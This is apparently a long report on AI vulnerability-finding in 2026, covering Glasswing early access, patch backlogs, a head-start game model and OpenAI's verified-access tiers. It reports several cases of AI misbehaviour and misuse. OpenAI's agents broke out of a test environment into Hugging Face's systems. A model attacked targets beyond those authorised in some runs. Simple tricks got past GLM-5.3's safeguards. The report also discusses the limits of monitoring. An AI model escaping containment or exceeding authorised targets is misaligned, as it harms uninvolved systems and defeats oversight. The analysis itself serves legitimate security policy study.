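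The fall in the zero-day share is weak evidence that defenders were getting ahead. Zero-days fell by 60% to 70% as a share of all flaws, but their number stayed at about four a month. That number should have fallen too if members were finding flaws before attackers could use them. Vendors often learn of a zero-day because somebody notices an attack, whereas a flaw found by scanning code usually has no known attacks. Adding thousands of scanned flaws to the total therefore lowers the zero-day share almost automatically.

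Zero-day use could still fall later. Attackers had probably developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September before the launch, so removing flaws in April would not have stopped them. And with four cases a month, six months is too short to detect even a fairly large drop.

In some good news for supporters of early access, there was no detectable rise in attacks, even though the number of public exploits rose by roughly two thirds relative to the large non-Chinese firms. That increase came about because researchers published working exploits for the members' new flaws at about the usual rate. A standard scoring system also gave the new flaws the same likelihood of being exploited as the old ones. The lack of a detectable rise fits a wider pattern. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) reports that real attacks on Microsoft products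 concentrate on a small, high-impact subset of flaws. Attackers seem to be limited more by time or staff than by the number of published flaws.

How much security the members gained depends on how many of the flaws they removed attackers would otherwise have found. Nobody has measured that.

### A fix is not an installed patch

Mosk's data end when the vendor or the Linux distribution releases a fix, so they don't show when users install it. Moody's found that organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit (reported in Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). Yet the security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (reported in Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

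The two figures come from different samples, so they don't combine into a single estimate of risk, but they suggest that on many machines, attacks on a flaw can begin months before the patch is installed. Early access might even lengthen the delay, because it gives users more patches to test and install, and a small IT team, such as a hospital's staff of two, doesn't get more time to do it. By late May, a single Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, according to Anthropic.

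### Severe flaws and the Firefox result

Other counts also rose sharply. Epoch AI (2026) tracks high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations. Before the Mythos announcement, their monthly record was about 490. They published about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July.

Epoch AI's count does not independently confirm Mosk's result, because both use the public CVE records and their lists of organisations overlap heavily. The count also has no comparison group, and organisations differ in what they report. Linux, for example, began assigning CVE numbers to thousands of bug fixes in 2024, as Epoch AI notes in its guide to the data.

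Money and attention may explain part of the rise. Anthropic gave Glasswing members large usage credits, and Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much to run them. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos. In June, Epoch AI judged that Mythos was clearly better than its predecessors at writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws might lie mainly in fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. If so, free credits for public models could have achieved some of the same gains without restricting anyone's access.

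Mozilla's work on Firefox shows what a well-organised project could do. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that Mythos identified 271 bugs for Firefox 150, 180 of which Mozilla rated "sec-high". In April Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs from all sources. Claude Opus 4.6 had earlier found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, but that was a different effort, so the figures are not a fair comparison of the two models.

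Mozilla built a system on top of its existing testing tools that used the model to run many searches for bugs in parallel, generated test cases and removed duplicates. The system connected to the process Mozilla already used to assign bugs, check patches and ship releases. Firefox also updates itself by default, so its fixes reach users faster than most.

### The backlog in open-source software

Anthropic has also been scanning open-source projects itself. According to its dashboard, its models produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities between November 2025 and November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Of the 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers, 1,862 had gone through that review. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly without it, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings.

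Anthropic also keeps a public ledger, in which each finding has a coded entry that reveals more detail over time. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck sorted the ledger's 7,349 entries. Garrity counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, 193 awaiting a report, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries.

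KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, compared Anthropic's dashboard with the ledger and found that the dashboard's 629 patches include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, while the ledger labels only 217 of those flaws "fixed". The difference matters for one of VulnCheck's harshest criticisms, that Anthropic recorded just 15 new fixes between September and November. The dashboard's figure rose by 208 over about the same period, from the 421 that Garrity (2026) cites in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

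Even on the more generous count, maintainers are patching flaws more slowly than Anthropic reports them. When the ledger opened on 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws, 97 of which had been patched, according to a mailing-list message archived by Openwall (2026). The number of unpatched flaws has since tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. On average, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day in that period, and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if no new reports arrived.

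Maintainers won't need to patch everything, because some reports are wrong or unimportant. Anthropic's true positive rate of 94.2% covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed, about 17% of the total. It also counts duplicates and bugs that maintainers decline to fix as true positives, according to *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026). Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

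The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool that many other programs rely on, had a particularly poor experience with the 45 reports they received from Anthropic. Of the 34 published by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were real but of low severity, and nine still awaited a decision, according to VulnCheck. Since 26 October, the maintainers have accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, because of what they called an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. But curl is among the most heavily audited projects, so a new tool has less to find there than in most software.

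VulnCheck also attributes 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knows of attacks on only two of them. Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The low number of attacks is weak evidence either way, since attacks would also be rare if defenders found the flaws before attackers did. The count also excludes most of the flaws that Glasswing members found in their own products, because Anthropic would not normally be credited for those.

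### Why volunteers struggle more than large vendors

A vendor such as Microsoft employs people to check reports and to write and test patches. It can also slow its own search with Mythos when its programmers fall behind. Open-source maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, can't control how many reports strangers send them.

Pesoli and colleagues divide this work into five parts: generating candidate flaws, checking them, proving that they matter, preparing a fix, and the maintainer's review and release of that fix. Language models make the first part very easy, but much of the rest still takes human time.

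A hypothetical example shows how much more it can cost to review and fix flaws than to find them. Suppose a model produces 100 candidates at $20 each, and a reviewer spends two hours on each at $100 an hour. Half are real, and each of those takes a maintainer six hours to fix and release, also at $100 an hour. The total is $52,000, or $1,040 per fix, of which the model accounts for $40. A company can pay for the other $1,000 of work, but a volunteer project needs people with time to do it. The $4 million in cash that Anthropic gave to open-source security at launch would come to less than $800 for each flaw it has reported.

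Anthropic has run into the same limit. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". It responded with OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly scans projects whose maintainers sign up. Maintainers get the results sooner but do more of the checking.

AI could also help repair vulnerabilities, but early tests were discouraging. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious vulnerabilities, including Copy Fail. The models rarely closed every route of attack without breaking something else. Some patches passed the tests but left the cause of the flaw in place, which is particularly bad for maintainers with little time to look closely. Developers have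 since released stronger models, which may do better. Until maintainers can trust such patches without careful review, finding vulnerabilities faster will mostly add to their backlog.

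## How long a head start should last: a model with numbers

A head start that is too short ends before users have installed the patches, while one that is too long keeps a useful model from everyone outside the vetted group and costs the developer sales. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, July 2026) quantifies this trade-off by treating the release of a model as a game between a developer, a defender and an attacker.

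The developer moves first. It can release the model to the defender and the attacker at once, give it to the defender W weeks earlier, or keep it from both. The defender and the attacker then race over the flaws in some software, each making the best use of whatever model it has. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a plan and the others respond to it.

### The race over each flaw

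The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack every week. Once the defender ships a patch, the attacker can also work out an exploit faster by comparing the patched program with the old one.

Each week, each side takes one action on one flaw. The chance of success depends on which model that side has, except that shipping a tested patch always succeeds. A side that fails can try again the next week. The table gives the paper's weekly success rates for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, which the paper treats as the previous generation.

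| Action | Side | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Both | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Write an exploit | Attacker | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Work out an exploit from a patch | Attacker | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Write a patch | Defender | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Test a patch | Defender | 0.29 | 0.37 |

Mythos Preview improved most at writing exploits, where its rate nearly doubled. Its rate for writing patches rose by less than a third.

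The paper assumes that users install a patch evenly over nine weeks, so a third of machines are safe three weeks after it ships. A week of attacks on the flaw does one unit of damage when no machine has the patch, and two thirds of a unit when a third of machines have it.

The developer wants to limit this damage, but it also loses something for every week it withholds the model from the attacker:

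payoff = defender welfare − 0.05 × weeks withheld

Defender welfare is the negative of total damage, minus a small penalty for each action the defender takes. The number of weeks withheld is 0 for an immediate release, W for a head start, and 48 (the length of the game) if the developer never releases the model.

Landolt and colleagues solve the race for every possible W, working backwards from the last week to find each side's best play. They then pick the W with the highest payoff. The race has a single value because it is zero-sum, meaning the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses.

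### One flaw, worked through

An action that succeeds with probability p each week takes 1/p weeks on average. Suppose both sides get Mythos Preview on the same day. The attacker needs 1/0.31 = 3.2 weeks to find the flaw and 1/0.26 = 3.8 weeks to write an exploit, or about 7 weeks in total. The defender needs 3.2 weeks to find the flaw, 3.2 to write a patch, 2.7 to test it and 1 to ship it, or about 10 weeks in total.

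The attacker therefore has about three weeks before a patch exists, then nine more while it spreads. In the first three weeks, the attacker does about 3 units of damage. Over the next nine, the weekly damage falls steadily from one unit to zero, which adds 4.5, for a total of about 7.5.

If the attacker stays on Opus 4.6, it needs 4.5 weeks to find the flaw and 7.1 to write an exploit, about 12 in total. The defender still ships the patch after about 10 weeks, so users have started installing it before the first attack. The total damage is about 3 units, less than half as much as before. But two thirds or more of the machines are still exposed when the attacks begin, and the last of them get the patch only around week 19.

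This sketch uses average times and leaves out the attacker's shortcut. In the full game, an attacker sometimes gets lucky in the first few weeks, so a head start prevents a smaller share of the damage than in this sketch.

Landolt and colleagues argue that when both sides have the same model, the attacker's shorter path gives it the lead, but by their own rates this became true only recently. If both sides used OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, the defender would ship a patch after about 35 weeks and the attacker would be ready after about 39, because the model was so bad at writing exploits. The attacker moves narrowly ahead with Claude Opus 4.5. A head start still helps with the older models, because machines remain exposed for weeks after a patch ships.

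### Results of the full game

When there are two flaws and both sides use Mythos Preview, defender welfare is −13.22, roughly the damage from 13 weeks of attacks on a flaw that nobody has patched. If the attacker still uses Opus 4.6, welfare improves to −9.47 and attack frequency falls from 0.34 to 0.26.

Giving both sides a better model helps much less. When both move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, welfare barely changes, from −13.79 to −13.22, while the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender patches faster, but the attacker also starts attacking sooner. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Withholding the model from everyone doesn't help either, because both sides stay equal on the older model and the delay hurts the developer.

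The best window for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks. It improves welfare by 3.48 compared with immediate release, about 93% of what the defender would gain if the attacker never got the model. After subtracting 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 for the delay, the developer's payoff rises by 2.28. A window starting with the announcement on 7 April would have ended on 22 September.

With one flaw instead of two, the best window is only 12 weeks. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of flaws, and real software has thousands. The game is limited to three because the number of possible situations grows exponentially. A company can also work on many flaws at once, whereas the defender in the game acts on one per week.

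The paper tests its result on four successive releases, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, by drawing the success rates at random 150 times for each. Early access is the best choice in 80% to 95% of draws, depending on the release. The share is highest for Mythos Preview, for which the best window for one flaw is usually 9 to 15 weeks.

Of the five success rates, those for writing and testing patches affect the damage most. Speeding up this work therefore helps the defender a lot, whether or not attackers have the same model. Faster installation also helps. If patches reached every machine in about two weeks instead of nine, the attacker would have almost no use for the shortcut.

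### Where the success rates come from

Nobody has measured how likely Mythos Preview is to write a given exploit in a given week. Landolt and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 estimate the weekly rates while playing five different experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. They gave each simulated expert the results of hacking and programming benchmarks and the developers' documentation. The approach adapts the Delphi method, which pools the estimates of human experts.

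Five copies of one model probably share blind spots, so their disagreement is likely to understate the uncertainty. The 80% to 95% figure reflects only this disagreement. It is calculated with the cost of delay, the speed of installation and the one-action rule held fixed, so it is not the probability that early access is a good policy.

The game's time scale is very rough. Writing, testing and shipping a patch takes almost seven weeks in the game with Mythos Preview, but Linux developers patched Copy Fail nine days after the report. The attacker needs 3.4 weeks (1/0.29) to turn a patch into an exploit, although the paper notes that this now takes hours. Landolt and colleagues accept that their weeks only loosely match the calendar, and they present early access as the best strategy without claiming to know exactly how long it should last.

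Attackers may also be able to use the shortcut earlier than in the game, where they can't start on a patch until the defender has shipped it. Firefox is open source, so a fix can appear in its public code before users receive the update. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The paper behind the game finds that the shortcut's success rate matters least of the five factors, but it tests this without varying how early attackers can use the shortcut.

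Installation is probably slower than the paper assumes. Its nine-week installation period comes from an industry figure of 63 days for the average time to fix a flaw. But if installation proceeds evenly over nine weeks, the average machine gets the patch after four and a half weeks. Installation would have to take 18 weeks for the average to be nine. The game therefore probably understates the damage after a patch ships, with or without a head start.

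### The cost of delay

The figure of 0.05 per week means that a developer who withholds the model for a week loses a twentieth of what the defender loses from a week of attacks on one completely unpatched flaw. Landolt and colleagues could not find public data on this, so they tried values from 0 to 0.5 and chose one for which the best window is neither zero nor the whole game. Higher values shorten the window. At about 0.145 per week, the loss from a 24-week delay would equal the benefit, though a shorter delay might still be worthwhile.

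The payoff also assumes that the developer cares as much about damage to other people's computers as about its own costs. A company that cares less would choose a shorter window than is best for society, according to the paper.

The attacker in the game always does as much damage as it can, which makes the benefit of a head start look larger. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his earlier argument that even an open-weight Mythos in April would have accelerated existing risks rather than caused a disaster. He had noted that little visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3 became available for download. By the end of October, after a wave of critical vulnerabilities and several reported hacks, he still largely held this view but was nervous about it. If he is right, a week of attacker access does less damage relative to the harm from delay, and the best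 head start is shorter.

### Defenders who are left out

The game has one defender, who gets the new model and can patch everything. In practice, early access went first to about 50 organisations and later to about 200. A company outside the group stays on the older model, as the attacker does. If both use Opus 4.6, the attacker is ready after about 12 weeks and the company ships its patch after about 13.

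For that company, the head start works like not releasing the model at all. The company is still slightly better off than if everyone had Mythos Preview, since the attacker would then lead by three weeks instead of one and a half. But unless a member finds the flaw and reports it, the company doesn't get the advantage that makes early access attractive in the paper.

Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes GLM-5.3, made a similar argument against restricted access, saying that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, Baptista and Chen reported in August. Some defenders do benefit from open-weight models. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used the earlier GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

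### When attackers get the model early

The game assumes the developer can keep the model from the attacker for exactly W weeks, but a leak or a rival model of the same strength would end the head start sooner. The table shows how an early end affects the race over a single flaw. It uses the paper's success rates and leaves out the shortcut. The defender has Mythos Preview from the start and ships its patch after 10.2 weeks on average.

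| Weeks until the attacker gets Mythos Preview | Average weeks until its exploit is ready | Compared with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 | 3.1 weeks before |
| 4 | 8.4 | 1.8 weeks before |
| 8 | 9.6 | 0.6 weeks before |
| 13 | 10.6 | 0.4 weeks after |
| 20 | 11.3 | 1.1 weeks after |
| 24 | 11.5 | 1.3 weeks after |
| Never | 11.7 | 1.5 weeks after |

The first 13 weeks of the head start delay the attacker by three and a half weeks on average, and the next 11 add less than a week, because by then the attacker has often finished its exploit with the older model and no longer needs the new one. A leak in week 20 of a 24-week window therefore does little harm when both sides began work on the flaw in week 0. It does more harm when the flaw is in code written later, which the game doesn't include.

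A leak on the first day is the worst case, because the defender gains nothing over immediate release and the developer still loses the 1.2 for its delay. With the paper's figures for two flaws, a planned 24-week head start beats immediate release on average if the chance of such a leak is below about 65%. At the invented risk of 1% per organisation used earlier, a group of 50 would stay below that limit and a group of 120 would exceed it. The limit is too strict for most leaks, because they would happen later or, like the one on Mythos's first day, reach only a few people.

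### Rival models and the lag of open-weight models

A rival can end a head start by releasing a comparable model, even if nothing leaks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded two of the largest jumps it has seen in AI hacking ability in April 2026, one from Mythos Preview and the other from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber was already ahead of the newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. The GPT-5.5 models are closed, though, so OpenAI can refuse dangerous requests, monitor users and ban them.

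With an open-weight model, the developer loses those options, and users can remove the safeguards. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones therefore limits how long any developer can keep a capability from attackers.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put this lag at 4 to 7 months in July, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on a long simulated attack. Each attempt at the long attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either Opus model.

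GLM-5.3 followed in August. Z.ai announced it on the 14th but held back the files to strengthen its safeguards, because the model had become better at finding vulnerabilities than planned, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that selected security partners could use it in controlled environments in the meantime. These partners also had a head start, but only of two weeks. The files went online on 28 August, 143 days after the Mythos Preview announcement and 25 days before the paper's 24-week window would have closed.

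Researchers disagree about whether GLM-5.3 had caught up. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, treats it as one of the "similarly capable models" that Glasswing was meant to get ahead of. In the paper's simulated tests, simple tricks got around GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a reason to stress the danger. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) places GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached six or seven months earlier, before Mythos Preview.

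Both can be partly right, because GLM-5.3's skills are uneven. By Z.ai's own figures, it beat Fable 5 at finding known vulnerabilities, 84.5% to 83.8%, but was behind at writing exploits. At the paper's rates, an attacker who finds flaws as well as Mythos Preview but writes exploits only as well as Opus 4.6 needs about 10 weeks, roughly as long as the defender.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a clearer case of catching up. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described it as the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level, based on tests on three new simulated networks. Its weights became public in November, about five months after Mythos 5 and at least 29 weeks after Mythos Preview. A 24-week head start for Mythos Preview was therefore possible, but Anthropic couldn't have counted on a much longer one.

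Real attackers' capabilities also improved more gradually than in the game, where the attacker switches from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview the day after the window closes. Attackers had no open-weight equivalent of Opus 4.6 until GLM-5.2 came out in June, so those who couldn't get around Claude's safeguards started with weaker models than the game assumes. After that, each new open-weight release reduced the defenders' lead a little more.

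Estimates of general ability suggest a shorter lag, but they are a weaker guide to hacking ability. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) calculated an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind in early December. Such figures depend heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones, perhaps because developers can train their models for the public tests.

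If the lag on hacking stays at 4 to 7 months, the upper limit on the next head start is about 17 to 30 weeks. The paper's 24 weeks falls in the middle of that range, so a developer that planned for all 24 would have a substantial chance of being overtaken. Rivals' plans also matter, and a developer usually learns of them only when a rival announces a model.

### A standard 90-day window

A developer could use the same window for every powerful model instead of calculating a new one each time. An obvious choice is 90 days, which has long been the usual deadline for vendors to fix a reported flaw.

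A 90-day head start is about 13 weeks, which is close to the paper's best window for one flaw and about half its best window for two flaws. In the table above, it is just long enough for the average patch to ship before the average exploit is ready. With a four-week head start, about as long as the 30-day government review in Executive Order 14409, the attacker would still be almost two weeks ahead. Ninety days also fits within every recent estimate of how long open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking, while 24 weeks is longer than at least one of them.

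A fixed period would let software companies plan ahead, for example by keeping programmers free for the weeks after a new model arrives. It would also give the developer less room to shorten the window when a competitor launches something, or to extend it for favoured customers.

The same 90 days would apply to a minor update and to a jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, even though in the paper a bigger jump calls for a longer window. Ninety days may also be too short for hospitals and water companies, which often update their systems slowly and lack the staff to use a powerful model safely.

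A 2025 proposal for "differential access" aims to help defenders more than attackers by restricting access to AI more tightly as the danger increases. Developers would promote weak hacking tools widely, offer stronger ones to a managed group, and give the most dangerous only to a select few. If an organisation couldn't safely use the most dangerous tools itself, a trusted operator could keep control of them and test the organisation's defences.

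A standard window of any length would need a rule for ending it early. Once attackers can download an equally good open-weight model, restricting the closed one mostly keeps it from defenders.

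## Trusted Access for Cyber: OpenAI's tiers for verified defenders

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, two months before Anthropic started Project Glasswing. Anthropic invited Glasswing's first members, whereas OpenAI lets people and organisations apply and then verifies their identities, so it can admit far more of them. By early September, thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces had access, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). Glasswing had about 200 member organisations in June. OpenAI gave no exact number of people, and one organisation may have several workspaces.

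OpenAI had announced the plan in December 2025, after its models' success rate on capture-the-flag exercises rose from 27% to 76% in three months. The company wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it would need filters and monitoring as well as user vetting.

In April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes as a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests and can analyse compiled programs without their source code. In May, OpenAI launched Daybreak, a broader security initiative that includes the verified tiers and its coding tool, Codex. Since August, Daybreak has had two tiers, Blue and Red.

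### What each tier unlocks

OpenAI trains its public models to refuse some hacking requests, and separate filters block others.

Daybreak Blue removes the filters, but the model still refuses some requests because of its training. OpenAI recommends Blue to most defenders for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking patches. Blue users get general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, whose first customers needed the US government's approval.

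Daybreak Red provides models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less. It is for teams that develop exploits or carry out authorised attacks, and it requires separate approval.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives two examples of how responses differed under the earlier version of these tiers. When a user asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, the public GPT-5.5 refused and offered a tool to check for vulnerable versions instead. For a verified user, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on. When the verified user then asked it to run the exploit against a live website, it refused. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, built the attack tool and tested it on the local server.

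By August the gap between the tiers was very large. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models complete a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its filters and 2.0% without them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the new Red model, completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber.

So Blue makes almost no difference to the most sensitive work. But the test deliberately uses hard cases, so it doesn't measure how much Blue helps with ordinary defence. The 95% is also a risk as well as a benefit, because a thief who took over a Red account would get the same answers as its owner.

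At first, Red users mainly gained permission to do more, since OpenAI did not expect GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on one benchmark of turning known flaws into exploits, but worse on a test of finding flaws and writing useful reports about them. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, beats its parent model, GPT-6 Astra, on most cyber tasks. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that the security lab Irregular found the two broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps.

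### Early access or fewer restrictions

Verified users usually get a less restricted version of a model that the public already has, rather than pre-release access like Glasswing's. Astra is the main exception.

| Model | Month in 2026 | First users | Relation to the public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | April | Highest verified tiers | Less restricted version of GPT-5.4 |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | May | Defenders of critical infrastructure | Less restricted version of GPT-5.5, which came out two weeks earlier |
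| GPT-5.6-Cyber | August | Daybreak Red | Less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol, with extra training |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | A small group of "alpha testers" | Access before the public launch |
| GPT-6 Cyber | November | Selected Daybreak Red customers | Specialised version of Astra, which was already out |

Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. In one expert-led test, it took over a computer through a file opened in a well-protected browser. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) set out a staged release, in which a small group would get the advanced cyber functions first, followed by Daybreak Blue users. OpenAI picked the first group itself. The alpha testers included the US government and companies already in the trusted access programme, but OpenAI declined to name them, Fortune (2026) reported.

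Early access gives defenders a head start that ends on launch day. Access to a less restricted version can keep them ahead for longer, but only while the public version's safeguards hold. If attackers can easily get around those safeguards, they effectively have the new model from launch day. When OpenAI tested attempts to do this, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the requests and Astra refused 91.5%. These figures count only the models' own refusals, and the filters should catch some of the requests that the models don't refuse.

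### Checks, monitoring and loss of access

Individuals start with an automated identity check. OpenAI compares its approach to the "know your customer" rules under which banks verify their clients' identities. Organisations fill in a form about who they are, their existing relationship with OpenAI and how they want to use the models. Their answers become part of their contract with OpenAI, so a false statement could breach it.

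Since 1 September, OpenAI has also required a hardware security key, a small physical device, to log in to any individual Daybreak account. Its May rules allowed organisations to attest instead that their own login system resists phishing. By default, requests to GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's programming interface must come from approved networks, so a stolen access key is of little use elsewhere.

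OpenAI monitors what members do after it admits them. It may therefore limit access to the permissive models for customers with "zero data retention", whose requests it keeps no record of, and on other companies' platforms, where it knows less about who the user is and what they are doing.

OpenAI's announcements explain how to join in much more detail than how a member loses access. In December 2025 the company said it may respond to suspicious activity by blocking an answer, sending the request to a weaker model, or referring the case for enforcement. Automated systems and human reviewers then consider how serious the activity was and whether the user had done it before. With Astra, accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk also get a version that refuses more requests. A user can therefore lose part of their access without OpenAI closing the account.

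### OpenAI's argument against a small circle

OpenAI does not think it is "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wants objective criteria that a largely automated system can apply to large and small organisations alike. It also argues that risk depends on the user and the use as well as the model, so good evidence about a user should matter more than whether the user is on a list.

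OpenAI turned this approach into policy in its April action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*. The plan would extend trusted access to federal, state and local government and to smaller operators of critical infrastructure. TechInformed summarises its five themes as access, coordination between government and industry, model security, visibility into how people use the models, and consumer protection.

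These are roughly the organisations that Glasswing left out at first, but many of them could not do much with a powerful model on their own. To address this, OpenAI committed $1 billion in September to subsidised access, training and technical support, with water companies, electricity grids, local governments and community banks among the priorities. It hopes defenders will use up the subsidised access within six months. It also lets security companies and consultancies such as CrowdStrike, IBM and PwC use the models on behalf of their customers. The customer receives the findings, but only the partner has access to the model, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026).

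OpenAI sells access to these models, so its principles also serve its commercial interests. But people outside the company make similar arguments. Security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check software before releasing it. He expects attackers to avoid closed models, where dedicated teams can watch and block them, and to use open-weight models instead. He therefore wants closed models with strong cyber abilities to be widely available, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse.

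Saxe's argument works better for a general release than for Daybreak Red. An attacker who writes exploits stands out at least a little on a public account, but not on a penetration tester's account, which is meant for that work.

### Borrowed accounts and requests that look alike

An identity check confirms who opened an account, but not who is using it six months later or what that person intends. A dishonest employee of a real security company would pass one. A hardware key stops most thieves who have only a password, but it doesn't stop a member from lending the account to a friend, or malware from using a computer that is already logged in. The outsiders who reached Mythos on its first day had help from someone with legitimate access through a contractor.

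The partner scheme adds another layer of people to trust. OpenAI can vet a consultancy, but the consultancy has to make sure its customer owns the systems it wants tested.

It is often hard to judge intent from a request alone. In one of OpenAI's August examples, the user asks for a tool that gets around the Mac's password store and decrypts the cookies saved by the Chrome browser. Cookies keep people logged in to websites, so a thief who steals them can get into an account without its password. A company might want such a tool to test whether its security software detects the theft, but a criminal would need almost the same code. GPT-5.6-Cyber helped with the request, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused even with Blue access.

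Monitoring has trouble with this too, because attackers should be rare among verified users. Suppose that 10,000 members each make ten sensitive requests a day, and that ten of the members are attackers. A monitor that flags 90% of the attackers' requests and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else's would produce 90 correct alarms a day and about 1,000 false ones. OpenAI would have to investigate every alarm or block a lot of honest work. These numbers are invented, but a larger programme makes the problem worse unless the share of attackers also rises. Looking at an account's behaviour over weeks should work better than judging single requests, and OpenAI has extended its monitoring of high-risk users in this direction.

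A serious incident in July involved no outside user. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards when its agents broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved, and OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. But vetting customers does not stop a model from attacking systems they never asked it to attack.

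OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the targets that a user has authorised. To test this, OpenAI gives the model a difficult task in an environment with other services that are easy to break into. Without safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber went beyond the authorised targets in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. With the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber stayed within them in every run.

### Defenders whom the safeguards block

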